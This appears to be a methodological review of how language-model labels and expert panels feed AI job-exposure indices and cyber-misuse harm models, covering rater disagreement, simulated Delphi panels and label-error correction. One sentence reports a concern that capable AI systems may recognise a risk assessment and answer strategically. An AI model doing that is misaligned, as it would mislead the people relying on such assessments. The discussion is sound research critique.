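AI has improved a lot since 2023, so a newer model's higher exposure scores may be accurate. GPT-5's scores were about twice GPT-4's, according to the Financial Times, and Yin attributes part of the rise to newer models having information about recent AI that GPT-4 lacked. GPT-4's estimate of 10 percent for economists looks too low for the AI of 2025.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 all date from 2025, so progress can't explain why they disagreed. Gemini gave the lowest scores. Yin's opinion article calls the measure "direct exposure", which suggests the scores count only E1, the label GPT-4 gave to 13.5 percent of tasks in 2023. If so, Gemini found about as much exposure as GPT-4 had, and Claude found nearly four times as much. Some of this gap comes from differences in how the models interpreted the question. Claude rated managers, from chief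 executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low.

The Financial Times also reports that GPT-4's scores match real AI use better than newer models' scores do. The newer scores may be too high, or use may lag behind ability and catch up later. Another possible explanation is that the comparison used Anthropic's measure of Claude use, which would favour GPT-4. Mouchel and colleagues point out that this measure counts a task only if GPT-4's 2023 labels gave it at least 0.5. Their own comparison used the measure, yet the plain average of seven newer models' scores still separated used from unused tasks better than GPT-4's labels did.

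To separate progress in AI from the effect of changing the rater, a team has to change only one at a time. Dominski and Lee (2025) had language models score tasks for successive stages of AI technology, which keeps the rater the same while the technology changes. Suppose an old model gives tasks an average score of 0.30 for a described 2023 system and 0.40 for a described 2026 system, while a new model gives 0.45 and 0.55. A team that used the old model in 2023 and the new one in 2026 would report a rise from 0.30 to 0.55. Only 0.10 of that rise reflects better technology, and the other 0.15 comes from replacing the rater.

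The old model has no information about what 2026 systems can do, so the description has to include it, preferably with test results. Having people relabel the same few hundred tasks every year would be a further check. Their standards may drift too, but the whole group wouldn't be replaced at once, as a model is when a new version comes out.

### Sending experts the disputed items

Because expert time is expensive, a team can run several models and send experts only the tasks that the models label differently. This catches many errors per hour of expert time, but it misses the errors that all the models share.

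*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) used a better design, which included items the models agreed on. Four models rated 2,087 general work activities for how well AI could perform them and, from 1 to 5, for how much harm a failure would do. Then 31 experts checked 100 of the activities, chosen according to how much the models disagreed about the harm. Experts and models ranked the activities very similarly on what AI could do, with a correlation of 0.88, but their average harm ratings differed.

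| Activities | Models | Technology experts | Risk and management experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agreed exactly (49) | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Models disagreed widely (34) | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

The models scored the disputed activities lower than the experts did and the agreed ones slightly higher. If Gao and Huang had checked only the disputed activities and raised every score by 0.35 points, the gap between the models and the risk and management experts, the scores for the agreed activities would have been 0.50 points too high instead of 0.15. The sample is small, and Gao and Huang warn that people and models may not use the scale in the same way, but in general a correction estimated on disputed items applies only to those items.

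Gao and Huang decided not to correct the scores. They argue that the experts' higher ratings reflect legal liability, which their formula already penalises later, so a correction would count it twice. This concern is reasonable, but the decision can affect an activity's automation score. An activity that the models rate 3.4 is rounded down to 3. Adding 0.35 would bring it to 3.75, which rounds to 4, and the formula would then cap its automation score at 0.3. It would have been useful to publish the index with and without the correction.

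Agreement between repeated answers from one model is even weaker evidence. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) had one model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities relate to 52 human abilities. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times in each of four roles, including robotics engineer and occupational therapist. Averaging the 20 ratings reduces noise, but it doesn't correct the model's errors about robots, because all four roles share them. The researchers also checked the model's ratings against a human survey.

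A team can combine the two kinds of check by having experts label all the disputed items and a random sample of the rest. Suppose three models label 1,000 tasks. They agree that 400 are exposed and that 400 are not, and they disagree about 200. Experts label the 200 disputed tasks and find 70 exposed. If the team stops there, it will report that 470 tasks, or 47 percent, are exposed.

Now suppose the experts also label 40 random tasks from each of the two groups on which the models agreed. They reject 8 of the 40 that the models called exposed, and find 2 exposed among the 40 that the models called safe. Scaling these results up gives 320 exposed tasks in the first group and 20 in the second. Adding the 70 exposed tasks among the disputed ones brings the total to 410, or 41 percent. The extra 80 labels lower the estimate by 6 points, correcting an error the team could not have found by checking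 only the disputed tasks.

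## Building estimates of harm from expert-set parameters

Estimates of the harm AI could do usually come from multiplying a few numbers, so if one of them is ten times too high, the estimate is too. A single wrong label hardly changes an exposure index, because the index averages thousands of labels. Murray and colleagues set out a method for building harm estimates in December 2025. The method's main application so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine kinds of cyberattack.

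### From a scenario to a yearly loss

A risk model starts with a scenario, which specifies who attacks, whom they attack and by what means. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in their example lists, far too many to model in detail. The cybersecurity researchers chose nine, favouring attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help with. They split each scenario into four factors:

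yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming the previous one succeeded. If five steps each have an 80 percent chance, the attempt succeeds 33 percent of the time. Raising each chance to 90 percent increases the success rate to 59 percent, so a modest gain at every step nearly doubles the losses.

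Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate, but Murray and colleagues point out that experts who judge narrow steps may each picture a different attack, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. The list of steps also leaves out routes that an expert would have taken into account when judging the attack as a whole.

The researchers then set a baseline value for each factor, assuming AI gives attackers no real help. They base these values on incident reports, government data and security companies' figures, and a specialist reviews them. Finally, experts estimate each factor again for attackers who have AI.

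One scenario is ransomware aimed at small companies, in which criminals block access to data or threaten to publish it unless the victim pays. The first two rows below come from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) and show the baseline and a human panel's median answers for the most capable AI the panel considered. The success and damage figures are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With very capable AI | Change |
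|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 30 | × 3 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $300,000 | $400,000 | × 1.33 |
| Yearly loss | $30 million | $384 million | × 12.8 |

The yearly loss rises almost thirteenfold, even though no factor more than triples. The result also depends on two assumptions that a headline would probably omit. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, and they don't model how defenders would respond. The loss would be smaller if safeguards stopped most criminals from using the AI, or if companies used AI to improve their defences.

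### What the nine experts had to estimate

For the ransomware scenario, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round IDEA procedure. No human panel estimated AI's effect in the other eight scenarios.

The experts' main job was to connect AI test results to the factors in the model. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks, and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For every factor, the experts estimated its value if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve a given task and all easier ones but usually failed at harder ones. With ten factors and five tasks per factor, each expert had to make 50 estimates. IDEA requires four numbers per estimate, so a full round required 200 numbers from each expert.

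Once this mapping exists, anyone can update the risk estimate for a new AI system from its test results, without consulting the experts again. But nobody has measured how solving security puzzles translates into real attacks. A puzzle result is some evidence of whether AI can help with a technical step, but much weaker evidence of how many people would take up crime. The researchers also found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they used the same two benchmarks for that. Their "state of the art" was the AI of October 2025, so those results are now historical.

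The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. A step that already succeeds 60 percent of the time can become at most 1.67 times as likely to succeed, but the number of attackers could grow tenfold. Less disagreement about probabilities therefore doesn't show that the experts understood them better. The experts may also have been unsure what very capable AI would change, since nobody had yet seen criminals use it.

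The researchers checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they saw disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. So some experts were about as confident when their estimates were far from the average as when they were close to it. This could be overconfidence, but an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to give a narrow range far from the average.

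Two sets of answers looked faulty. One expert gave a value one third of the stated baseline, although the question was how much AI would help attackers. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI capability. The second answer may be sincere, since someone could believe that AI makes no difference to a particular factor. The first is harder to interpret. If the baseline is 30 groups of attackers and the expert answers 10, then in the model AI cuts the number to a third. But if the expert thinks there were only 5 groups before AI, the answer means that AI doubles the number. Asking each expert for their own baseline would distinguish a mistake from a disagreement about the starting point. Because the nine experts are weighted equally, one expert misreading a question affects a ninth of the simulated results.

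### Does stating a baseline anchor the experts?

The baseline gives experts information they need, but it could also anchor their estimates. Murray and colleagues tested this on one of the specialists who reviewed the baselines. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent, along with the reasons for them, and the specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person, and an expert who rejects a badly wrong number may still be influenced by a slightly wrong one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists anchoring among its limitations.

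It is unclear from the ransomware panel's first answers whether the experts were anchored to the baselines they were given. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the stated baseline for the average ransom was $550,000. The experts' median was exactly the same for the two weakest levels of AI and rose to $750,000 for the strongest. Anchoring could explain this, but the experts may instead have believed that weak AI wouldn't help criminals get larger payments. Their estimates of the number of attackers were further from the baseline, with a mean of 22 groups even for the weakest AI, compared with a baseline of 10.

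Withholding the baseline would be a mistake, because experts would then have to guess the current number of attackers, adding their errors about the present to their errors about AI. It would be better to ask each expert for a private estimate first, then show them the baseline and its sources and let them revise. The researchers could also measure the baseline's influence on the answers by showing it to half the panel from the start, though nine people are too few for a precise result.

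The estimates also depend on the baseline, which is hard to measure because attackers rarely publish their failures, victims often hide successful attacks, and sources can give widely different values for the same statistic. If the baseline assumes 10 groups when there are really 20, but the experts are right that AI would triple the number, the estimated multiple is still correct but the estimated dollar loss is half what it should be. This is a good reason to trust the multiples more than the dollar totals.

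### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some factors will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Errors in multiplied factors add on a logarithmic scale, where the sum of four independent errors of equal size is typically √4, or 2, times as large as one of them. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 3², or 9, in either direction. If all four errors move together, none cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

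For a central estimate of $10 million a year, the range is about $1.1 million to $90 million if the errors are independent, and about $120,000 to $810 million if they move together. If the logarithms of any two errors have a correlation of 0.3, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 21, compared with 9 for independent errors.

Some correlation is likely, because an expert who overestimates AI will probably overestimate how much it helps at every step. AI's abilities also tend to improve together, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They write that most current models assume independent factors and that this is rarely justified. But to estimate the correlations, the panel would need to judge every pair of factors, which means 10 pairs for five factors and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues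 see this as a reason to use fewer factors, and warn that added detail can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

Murray and colleagues use simulation to deal with part of the problem. They fit a probability distribution to each expert's range for each factor. The computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values, repeating this many times. Keeping each expert's answers together affects the result. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none. The product rises 16-fold in half the runs and stays the same in the other half, so the average multiplier is 8.5. Averaging the experts factor by factor before multiplying would give 1.5⁴, or about 5.

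This method preserves the differences between optimistic and pessimistic experts, but it misses other links, such as the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success. More people would presumably try if attacks became more likely to work. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about average harm, so they may not cover rare attacks that do enormous damage. Murray and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low where such attacks account for much of the harm.

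Anyone who reports a single number from such a model therefore needs to say whether it is a mean or a median. Suppose each parameter has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of 3 of its estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The mean of the parameters' product is then about 2.4 times its median if the errors are independent, and about 35 times if they move together. In practice, the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the results in the simulations based on the human ransomware panel.

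Anyone reporting a single number should also give a range and say how they assume the errors are related. If a regulator would act on an expected loss of $50 million, a central estimate of $10 million isn't enough reason not to act, because $50 million is well within the range even if the errors are independent.

### Replacing the experts with simulated panels

A single scenario can take a panel of human experts weeks or months of part-time work. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz used a language model to play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a threat analyst and a compliance officer. The model also played the mediator, who summarises the first answers before the simulated experts revise them. Repeating the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 cost about $11 and took 11 minutes.

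The panels were first tested on questions with known answers. They had to predict how well an AI agent had done on a security benchmark, given descriptions and results of other agents. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other results. This shows that the panels can use evidence well, but the task is easier than estimating the number of future attackers, for which there are no similar cases with known results.

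Lorenz and Fritz then compared the simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier study, two human panels had estimated the chance that criminals with AI help would complete one step of an attack. The human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points. On average, GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of one of them, and Opus 4.1's was within 13 points of the same panel. The simulated panels therefore fit within the range of human opinion, but agreeing with one of two human panels that differ this much is weak evidence of accuracy.

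In the ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on quantities. These are the final medians for the most capable AI:

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

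The two simulated panels' estimates of yearly attempts differ by a factor of 19, before anyone has estimated success or damage. Their written reasons don't explain the gap. Both panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but they disagreed widely about how tight those limits were.

The spread within a simulated panel is a poor indicator of such gaps. On the ransomware questions, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 points after the personas read the mediator's summary. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Like the four roles in the robotics study, the five personas share most of their model's errors. Their ranges are also too narrow to treat as reliable limits. On the benchmark questions, the ranges contained the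 true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

Discussion also made one error worse in the simulated panels. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who paid, and a payment rate of 30 percent. The experts were supposed to start from $550,000, and the human panel did. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The fifth Opus persona correctly answered $575,000 for the weakest AI, but lowered its answer to $275,000 after the summary showed it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate for the weakest AI was within 6 percent of $550,000. A cheap simulated panel could help find ambiguities like this before experts see the questions.

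The results for the other eight scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* depend entirely on simulated experts, which were five personas based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the ransomware scenario, where they could be compared with human experts, their estimates were up to 70 percent lower, and such gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together.

With the AI of October 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. The simulated experts' reasons for the lower estimates included the time attackers might waste on unreliable tools, but the researchers found that the shape of the ranges also lowered the estimates. For quantities, their model calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. For example, baseline values of 10, 20 and 160 give a mean of 42. If a simulated expert answers 15, 25 and 45 for attackers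 with AI, the most likely value rises by a quarter but the mean drops to 27. Estimated harm then falls, mostly because the simulated expert gave a narrower range. Researchers should check for this whenever an estimate moves in an unexpected direction.

Jackson and colleagues are also concerned about using AI to estimate the dangers of AI. The systems' answers reflect their training, and more capable systems may recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and answer strategically. Human experts have biases too, but they don't share a training process with the system being assessed.

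### What blocks validation

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is so difficult for AI risk because the catastrophes the models describe haven't happened, and waiting for enough of them to test a model would defeat its purpose. Records of near misses are also poor.

Even for ordinary cyberattacks, damage estimates vary widely between sources, and incident records often don't show whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes part of everyday work, there will also be fewer attacks without it to serve as a baseline, so researchers may have to recruit people for controlled studies to measure how much difference AI makes.

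Such studies can at least test parts of a model. If experts say that AI raises a beginner's chance of completing a step from 20 to 40 percent, researchers can have a group of beginners attempt the step in a safe test environment, give a random half of them access to AI, and compare the success rates. The workshop participants also favoured checking how much the total changes when one factor changes, and recording the assumptions behind every number so that researchers know which estimates to revisit when circumstances change. These checks can find weak points, but a model could pass all of them and still give the wrong total.

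Some participants regarded current models as lower bounds because they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. This is right only if the estimates for those scenarios aren't too high. A model that leaves out improvements in defence could overestimate the harm from each scenario it covers and still omit many others, so its total could be too high or too low.

### Why a rough model can still be useful

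Even with this much uncertainty, a regulator who decides whether to allow an AI system has to judge the risk, and without a model nobody else can see how. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that explicit numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, find the steps where protection would help most and state how uncertain an estimate is. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to refute than one that it will rise "significantly".

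Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to trust precise figures too much, and they don't claim that numbers make an assessment more accurate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact results for decisions. A rough model is most useful for comparing protective measures or deciding what to investigate next. Two models can give different estimates of the yearly loss and still show the same measure preventing more of it. A legal limit on total harm requires the estimate of the total to be right, which is much harder to establish.

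An explicit model can help show why two panels disagree, which ratings such as "serious" and "very serious" would not. The two simulated ransomware panels gave estimates of yearly attempts that differed 19-fold, reflecting a 6.5-fold difference in the number of attackers and a 2.9-fold difference in how often each one tries. A team with a limited budget for human experts should therefore first ask them how many people AI would draw into this kind of crime.

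## Carrying uncertainty through to the final figure

In a harm model, the simulation that multiplies the factors also carries their uncertainty into the total. Exposure studies average labels instead, and many publish a single percentage with no margin of error. Calculating that margin takes several steps because sampling, labelling and the choice of rater each add error.

### Sampling error and label error

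Suppose a team draws 70 tasks at random from a long list, and its panel labels 37 of them exposed. The share is 53 percent, with a standard error of √(0.53 × 0.47 / 70), or about 6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent interval of about 41 to 65 percent. This interval accounts for the random selection of tasks, but not for errors in the panel's labels.

Some labels will be wrong. Write *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of unexposed tasks that the panel labels exposed, and *g* for the false-negative rate, the share of exposed tasks that it labels unexposed. If the true share is *t*, the panel's yeses consist of the exposed tasks it gets right and the unexposed tasks it gets wrong:

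observed share = *t*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

*t* = (observed share − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains its use. With a false positive rate of 15 percent and a false negative rate of 5 percent, the corrected share is (0.529 − 0.15) / 0.80, or 47 percent. If the false positive rate is 25 percent instead, the corrected share is 40 percent.

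False positives and false negatives rarely cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected share is too high whenever the true share is below *f* / (*f* + *g*), where *f* is the false positive rate and *g* is the false negative rate. If *f* is 15 percent and *g* is 5 percent, the uncorrected share is too high for any true share below 75 percent.

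The correction also widens the interval, since dividing by 0.80 stretches the sampling error along with the estimate. And the team has to get the error rates from somewhere. It could run timed trials, in which workers do a task with and without AI. Say that trials of 100 other tasks find 40 exposed and 60 unexposed, and that the panel had missed 2 of the 40 and wrongly labelled 9 of the 60. With *p* for the observed share, Edwards and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected share is

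[*p*(1 − *p*)/70 + *g*(1 − *g*)*t*²/40 + *f*(1 − *f*)(1 − *t*)²/60] / (1 − *f* − *g*)²

The first term is the sampling error, and the other two come from estimating the error rates.

| What the interval allows for | Share exposed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 53% | 41–65% |
| Label errors of 15% and 5%, known exactly | 47% | 33–62% |
| The same rates, estimated from 100 trials | 47% | 31–64% |
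| Label errors of 25% and 5%, known exactly | 40% | 23–57% |

In this example the 60 unexposed tasks add about twice as much uncertainty as the 40 exposed ones, so further trials should concentrate on tasks that are probably unexposed. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, with about ten items of each kind, to decide how to divide the rest.

When the error rates are estimated from little evidence, the correction can make a figure almost useless. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, largely because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. In a worse case, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check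 whether recommended titles were in a catalogue, and for one catalogue the false-positive rate was estimated from three labels. Three of the four corrected shares came out below zero.

A poor rater causes the same problem even when its error rates are well known. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as its denominator approaches zero. If a rater has an error rate of 45 percent for each kind of error, the denominator is 0.10, and the 12-point sampling margin would grow to 117 points.

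### Why a sample of clear cases breaks the interval

Everything so far assumes that the panel's tasks were drawn at random. Suppose a list of 1,000 tasks has 150 that are clearly exposed, 150 that are clearly unexposed and 700 that are hard to judge. If 140 of the hard ones are exposed, the true share is 29 percent. A panel that labels only 70 of the clear cases will find about half of them exposed, with an interval of roughly 38 to 62 percent, which excludes the true share. Labelling all 300 clear cases would be worse, because the interval would narrow to 44 to 56 percent, even further from the true share.

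The label-error correction can't fix this. People make few mistakes on clear cases, so error rates measured on those cases would be near zero, and the correction would leave the 50 percent unchanged.

A team can give some items a higher chance of selection than others. According to Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, it must know each item's chance, and none may be zero. For example, it could label a tenth of the clear tasks and half of the hard ones, then count each clear task ten times and each hard task twice. Frey and Osborne picked the occupations they were surest about, so the doubtful ones had practically no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

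### Prediction-powered inference

Seventy labels leave a wide interval, and a language model can supply thousands more at little cost. Subtracting the model's average error, as in the earlier example of 10,000 tasks with 300 expert labels, is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out the intervals that go with it. They write the estimate as

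average of all model labels − average of (model label − human label) on the items with both

Suppose a model labels 40 percent of 10,000 tasks as exposed. People label a random 200 of those 10,000 tasks, and their labels average 0.08 lower than the model's on the same tasks. The corrected estimate is 0.40 − 0.08, or 32 percent.

The standard error has one part for each average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the human part is 0.30/√200, or 0.021. The model part is 0.49/√10,000, or 0.005. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.022. The human labels alone would also give an estimate of 0.32, but with a standard error of √(0.32 × 0.68 / 200), or 0.033. The team would need about 460 human labels to get a standard error of 0.022 without the model.

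The gain comes because the differences between the model's labels and people's labels vary less than the labels themselves. A standard deviation of 0.30 means the model and the people disagree on about one task in ten. If they disagreed on more than a third, the standard deviation would be about 0.60 and the standard error 0.043, which is larger than the standard error without the model.

Giving the model's labels less weight avoids this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every model label by a chosen weight, in both averages. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and with the best weight it is never less precise than the human labels alone. For the poor model, the best weight is about 0.2, which brings the standard error down to 0.032, barely below the 0.033 from human labels alone. For the good model, a weight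 of 0.75 lowers the standard error from 0.022 to 0.020.

In its basic form, the method needs human labels on a random sample of the same list, because a rater's overstatement depends on the share of tasks that are exposed. A rater with 15 percent false positives and 5 percent false negatives overstates that share by 3 points on a list where 60 percent of tasks are exposed, but by 11 points where 20 percent are. If the first list covered office tasks and the second the whole economy, a team that subtracted 3 points from the economy-wide figure would correct it by 8 points too little. Lee and colleagues point out that the label-error formula would still work there, provided the two error rates are the same on both lists.

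### Correcting towards the panel

Like any correction based on human labels, prediction-powered inference keeps the panel's shared bias. If the panel overrates AI and the true share is 22 percent, the method still gives 32 percent with an interval of 28 to 36. For subjective labels, Chew and Williams define the target as the label that an agreed review procedure would assign, and say that treating that label as an objective fact requires a further assumption.

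The definition stays fixed too. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes that these methods tend to deal with errors in the labels and leave aside the choice of definition. The study gave a model competing definitions of the same concept and paraphrases of a single definition. Subtracting the disagreement between paraphrases from the disagreement between definitions shows how much the definition matters. A team could run the same comparison on "halves the time" and "saves a quarter of the time" before asking any expert.

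Outside evidence can be used to correct the estimate further. If the panel's error rates match those found in the timed trials, its 32 percent becomes (0.32 − 0.15) / 0.80, or 21 percent, with an interval of 11 to 32 percent. This interval is much wider than before, and about 70 percent of the variance now comes from having only 60 unexposed tasks in the trials. Another 60 trials would therefore narrow the interval a good deal, while another 10,000 model labels would barely narrow it.

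### Nine language models, one index

A single model supplied the labels in these examples. Yin and colleagues showed that using a different model can change a study's conclusions, and the standard errors above don't account for that. Henseke and colleagues looked for a way to include this uncertainty.

The researchers combined 44 work activities, such as selling or reading long documents, with 25 broad occupational groups to make 1,100 cells. Three Gemini models from Google, five GPT models from OpenAI and GLM 5.2 rated every cell by giving probabilities for the labels E0 to E3. The threshold for exposure was a time saving of 25 percent, whereas Eloundou and colleagues had required 50 percent. For each of 5,784 British workers, the researchers then weighted the ratings by how important the worker had said each activity was in their job. This gave each worker nine scores, one from each model.

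The models largely agreed on the ranking, but the share of jobs they scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. Their average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, and newer models didn't generally give higher scores. The average score from Google's models fell from 0.40 to 0.29 over three generations.

Henseke and colleagues also changed one part of the rating process at a time and measured how well a single rating reproduces the ranking of the cells, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

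| What varied | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Developer | 0.756 |
| Model version within Google | 0.745 |

Running one model five times is a common check, but it measures variation between runs, which matters least. Comparing one model from each developer isn't enough either, because two versions of Google's model can differ as much as models from different companies.

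When the researchers raised the time-saving threshold from 25 to 50 percent and kept the rest of the prompt the same, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent. The two versions of the index still ranked the cells similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, and predicted workers' reported use of AI about equally well.

Changing the rubric did change the ranking. Eloundou and colleagues' original rubric uses one label instead of four probabilities. With that rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of only 0.57 with its own ranking under the main prompt, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. Part of the drop comes from ties, because a single label allows only three scores, but the ranks can be called stable only under the same rubric.

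Broad comparisons between groups of occupations vary less across models than the ranks of single occupations do. Workers in the two higher-skilled groups rank 37 percentile points above those in the two lower-skilled groups, and the gap is at least 31 points in every model. Media professionals rank third of 78 occupations overall, but between 1st and 15th depending on the model.

Because of all this, Henseke and colleagues use only percentile ranks in their later analyses. This is sensible for comparing occupations, but percentile ranks can't be used to estimate how many jobs are exposed, which is what most headlines are about.

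### Rubin-style pooling

To carry the disagreement between models into a result, the researchers run each analysis nine times, once with each model's scores. They average the nine estimates and combine the uncertainty with a formula that Rubin published in 1987 for surveys with missing answers. For *m* estimates,

total variance = average squared standard error + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance of the *m* estimates

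The first part is ordinary sampling error, and the second is disagreement between raters. Henseke and colleagues apply this to British pay and online job adverts. They compare occupations one interquartile range apart in exposure, roughly the 29th and 81st percentiles. The figures below, in log points (0.02 is about 2 percent), are calculated by hand from their published estimates.

| | Pay, 2023 to early 2026 | New job adverts, 2023 to mid-2026, allowing for remote work |
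|---|---|---|
| Range of the nine estimates | −0.023 to −0.018 | −0.015 to +0.167 |
| Average estimate | −0.020 | +0.094 |
| Average squared standard error | 0.000049 | 0.000088 |
| Variance between models × 10/9 | 0.0000025 | 0.0047 |
| Pooled standard error | 0.007 | 0.069 |
| Part of the variance due to the models | 5% | 98% |

The pay result hardly depends on the model. After 2022, hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell about 2 percent relative to pay in less exposed ones, and all nine estimates are statistically significant. But this isn't evidence that AI lowered pay, because the pay gap between the two groups had already narrowed between 2017 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

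For new job adverts, the initial estimates from all nine models showed a fall in more exposed occupations after 2022, averaging about 13 percent. But exposed jobs are mostly ones that people can do from home (the correlation is 0.82), and demand for those changed after the pandemic for other reasons. Once the researchers allowed for remote work, seven models showed a significant rise, of up to 18 percent, and two showed a small fall. The pooled estimate can't be distinguished from zero. A study that used only GPT-5.5 would have reported a large and apparently precise increase, whereas one that used only GPT-4o would have reported no effect.

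This happens because the models' scores agree on the big contrast between desk work and manual work. Adjusting for remote work removes most of that contrast and leaves the part of the scores that differs between models.

Rubin's formula suits this purpose only loosely, because it was meant for repeated random draws and Henseke and colleagues chose their nine models deliberately. There is therefore no guarantee that the pooled interval would contain a tenth model's estimate. Nine near-copies of GPT-5.5 would have produced little variance between models and a narrow interval. The researchers call their use of the formula a heuristic and also publish all nine individual estimates, which are more useful than the pooled one.

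### Clustering by occupation

Labels for tasks in the same occupation tend to be right or wrong together. If a panel misunderstands what exhibit clerks do, it may mislabel all five of their tasks. Suppose the 70 tasks in the first example come from 14 occupations, five from each, and errors within an occupation have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be with independent errors, by the same arithmetic as for experts with correlated errors. The 70 tasks provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the interval widens from 41 to 65 percent to 36 to 70 percent.

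Large datasets can hide this problem. The pay analysis covers 279,709 employees, but everyone in an occupation gets the same exposure score, so there are only 89 different scores to compare. Henseke and colleagues therefore cluster by occupation, which treats each occupation as one unit when calculating the standard error. In the advert analysis they cluster by combinations of occupation and local area, although the exposure score doesn't vary between areas. Clustering this way probably makes each model's own standard error too small, and so makes the share of variance attributed to disagreement between models, 98 percent in the table, too high. Even if the true standard errors were five times as large, that share would be about two thirds.

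Resampling can handle clustering and label error together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for 82 scientific papers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. For exposure labels the procedure would be:

1. Draw occupations at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before, and keep all the sampled tasks of each.
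2. Calculate the share of those tasks labelled exposed.
3. Draw new false-positive and false-negative rates that fit the results of the trials.
4. Apply the label-error correction.

After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval.

### Why shared bias stays invisible

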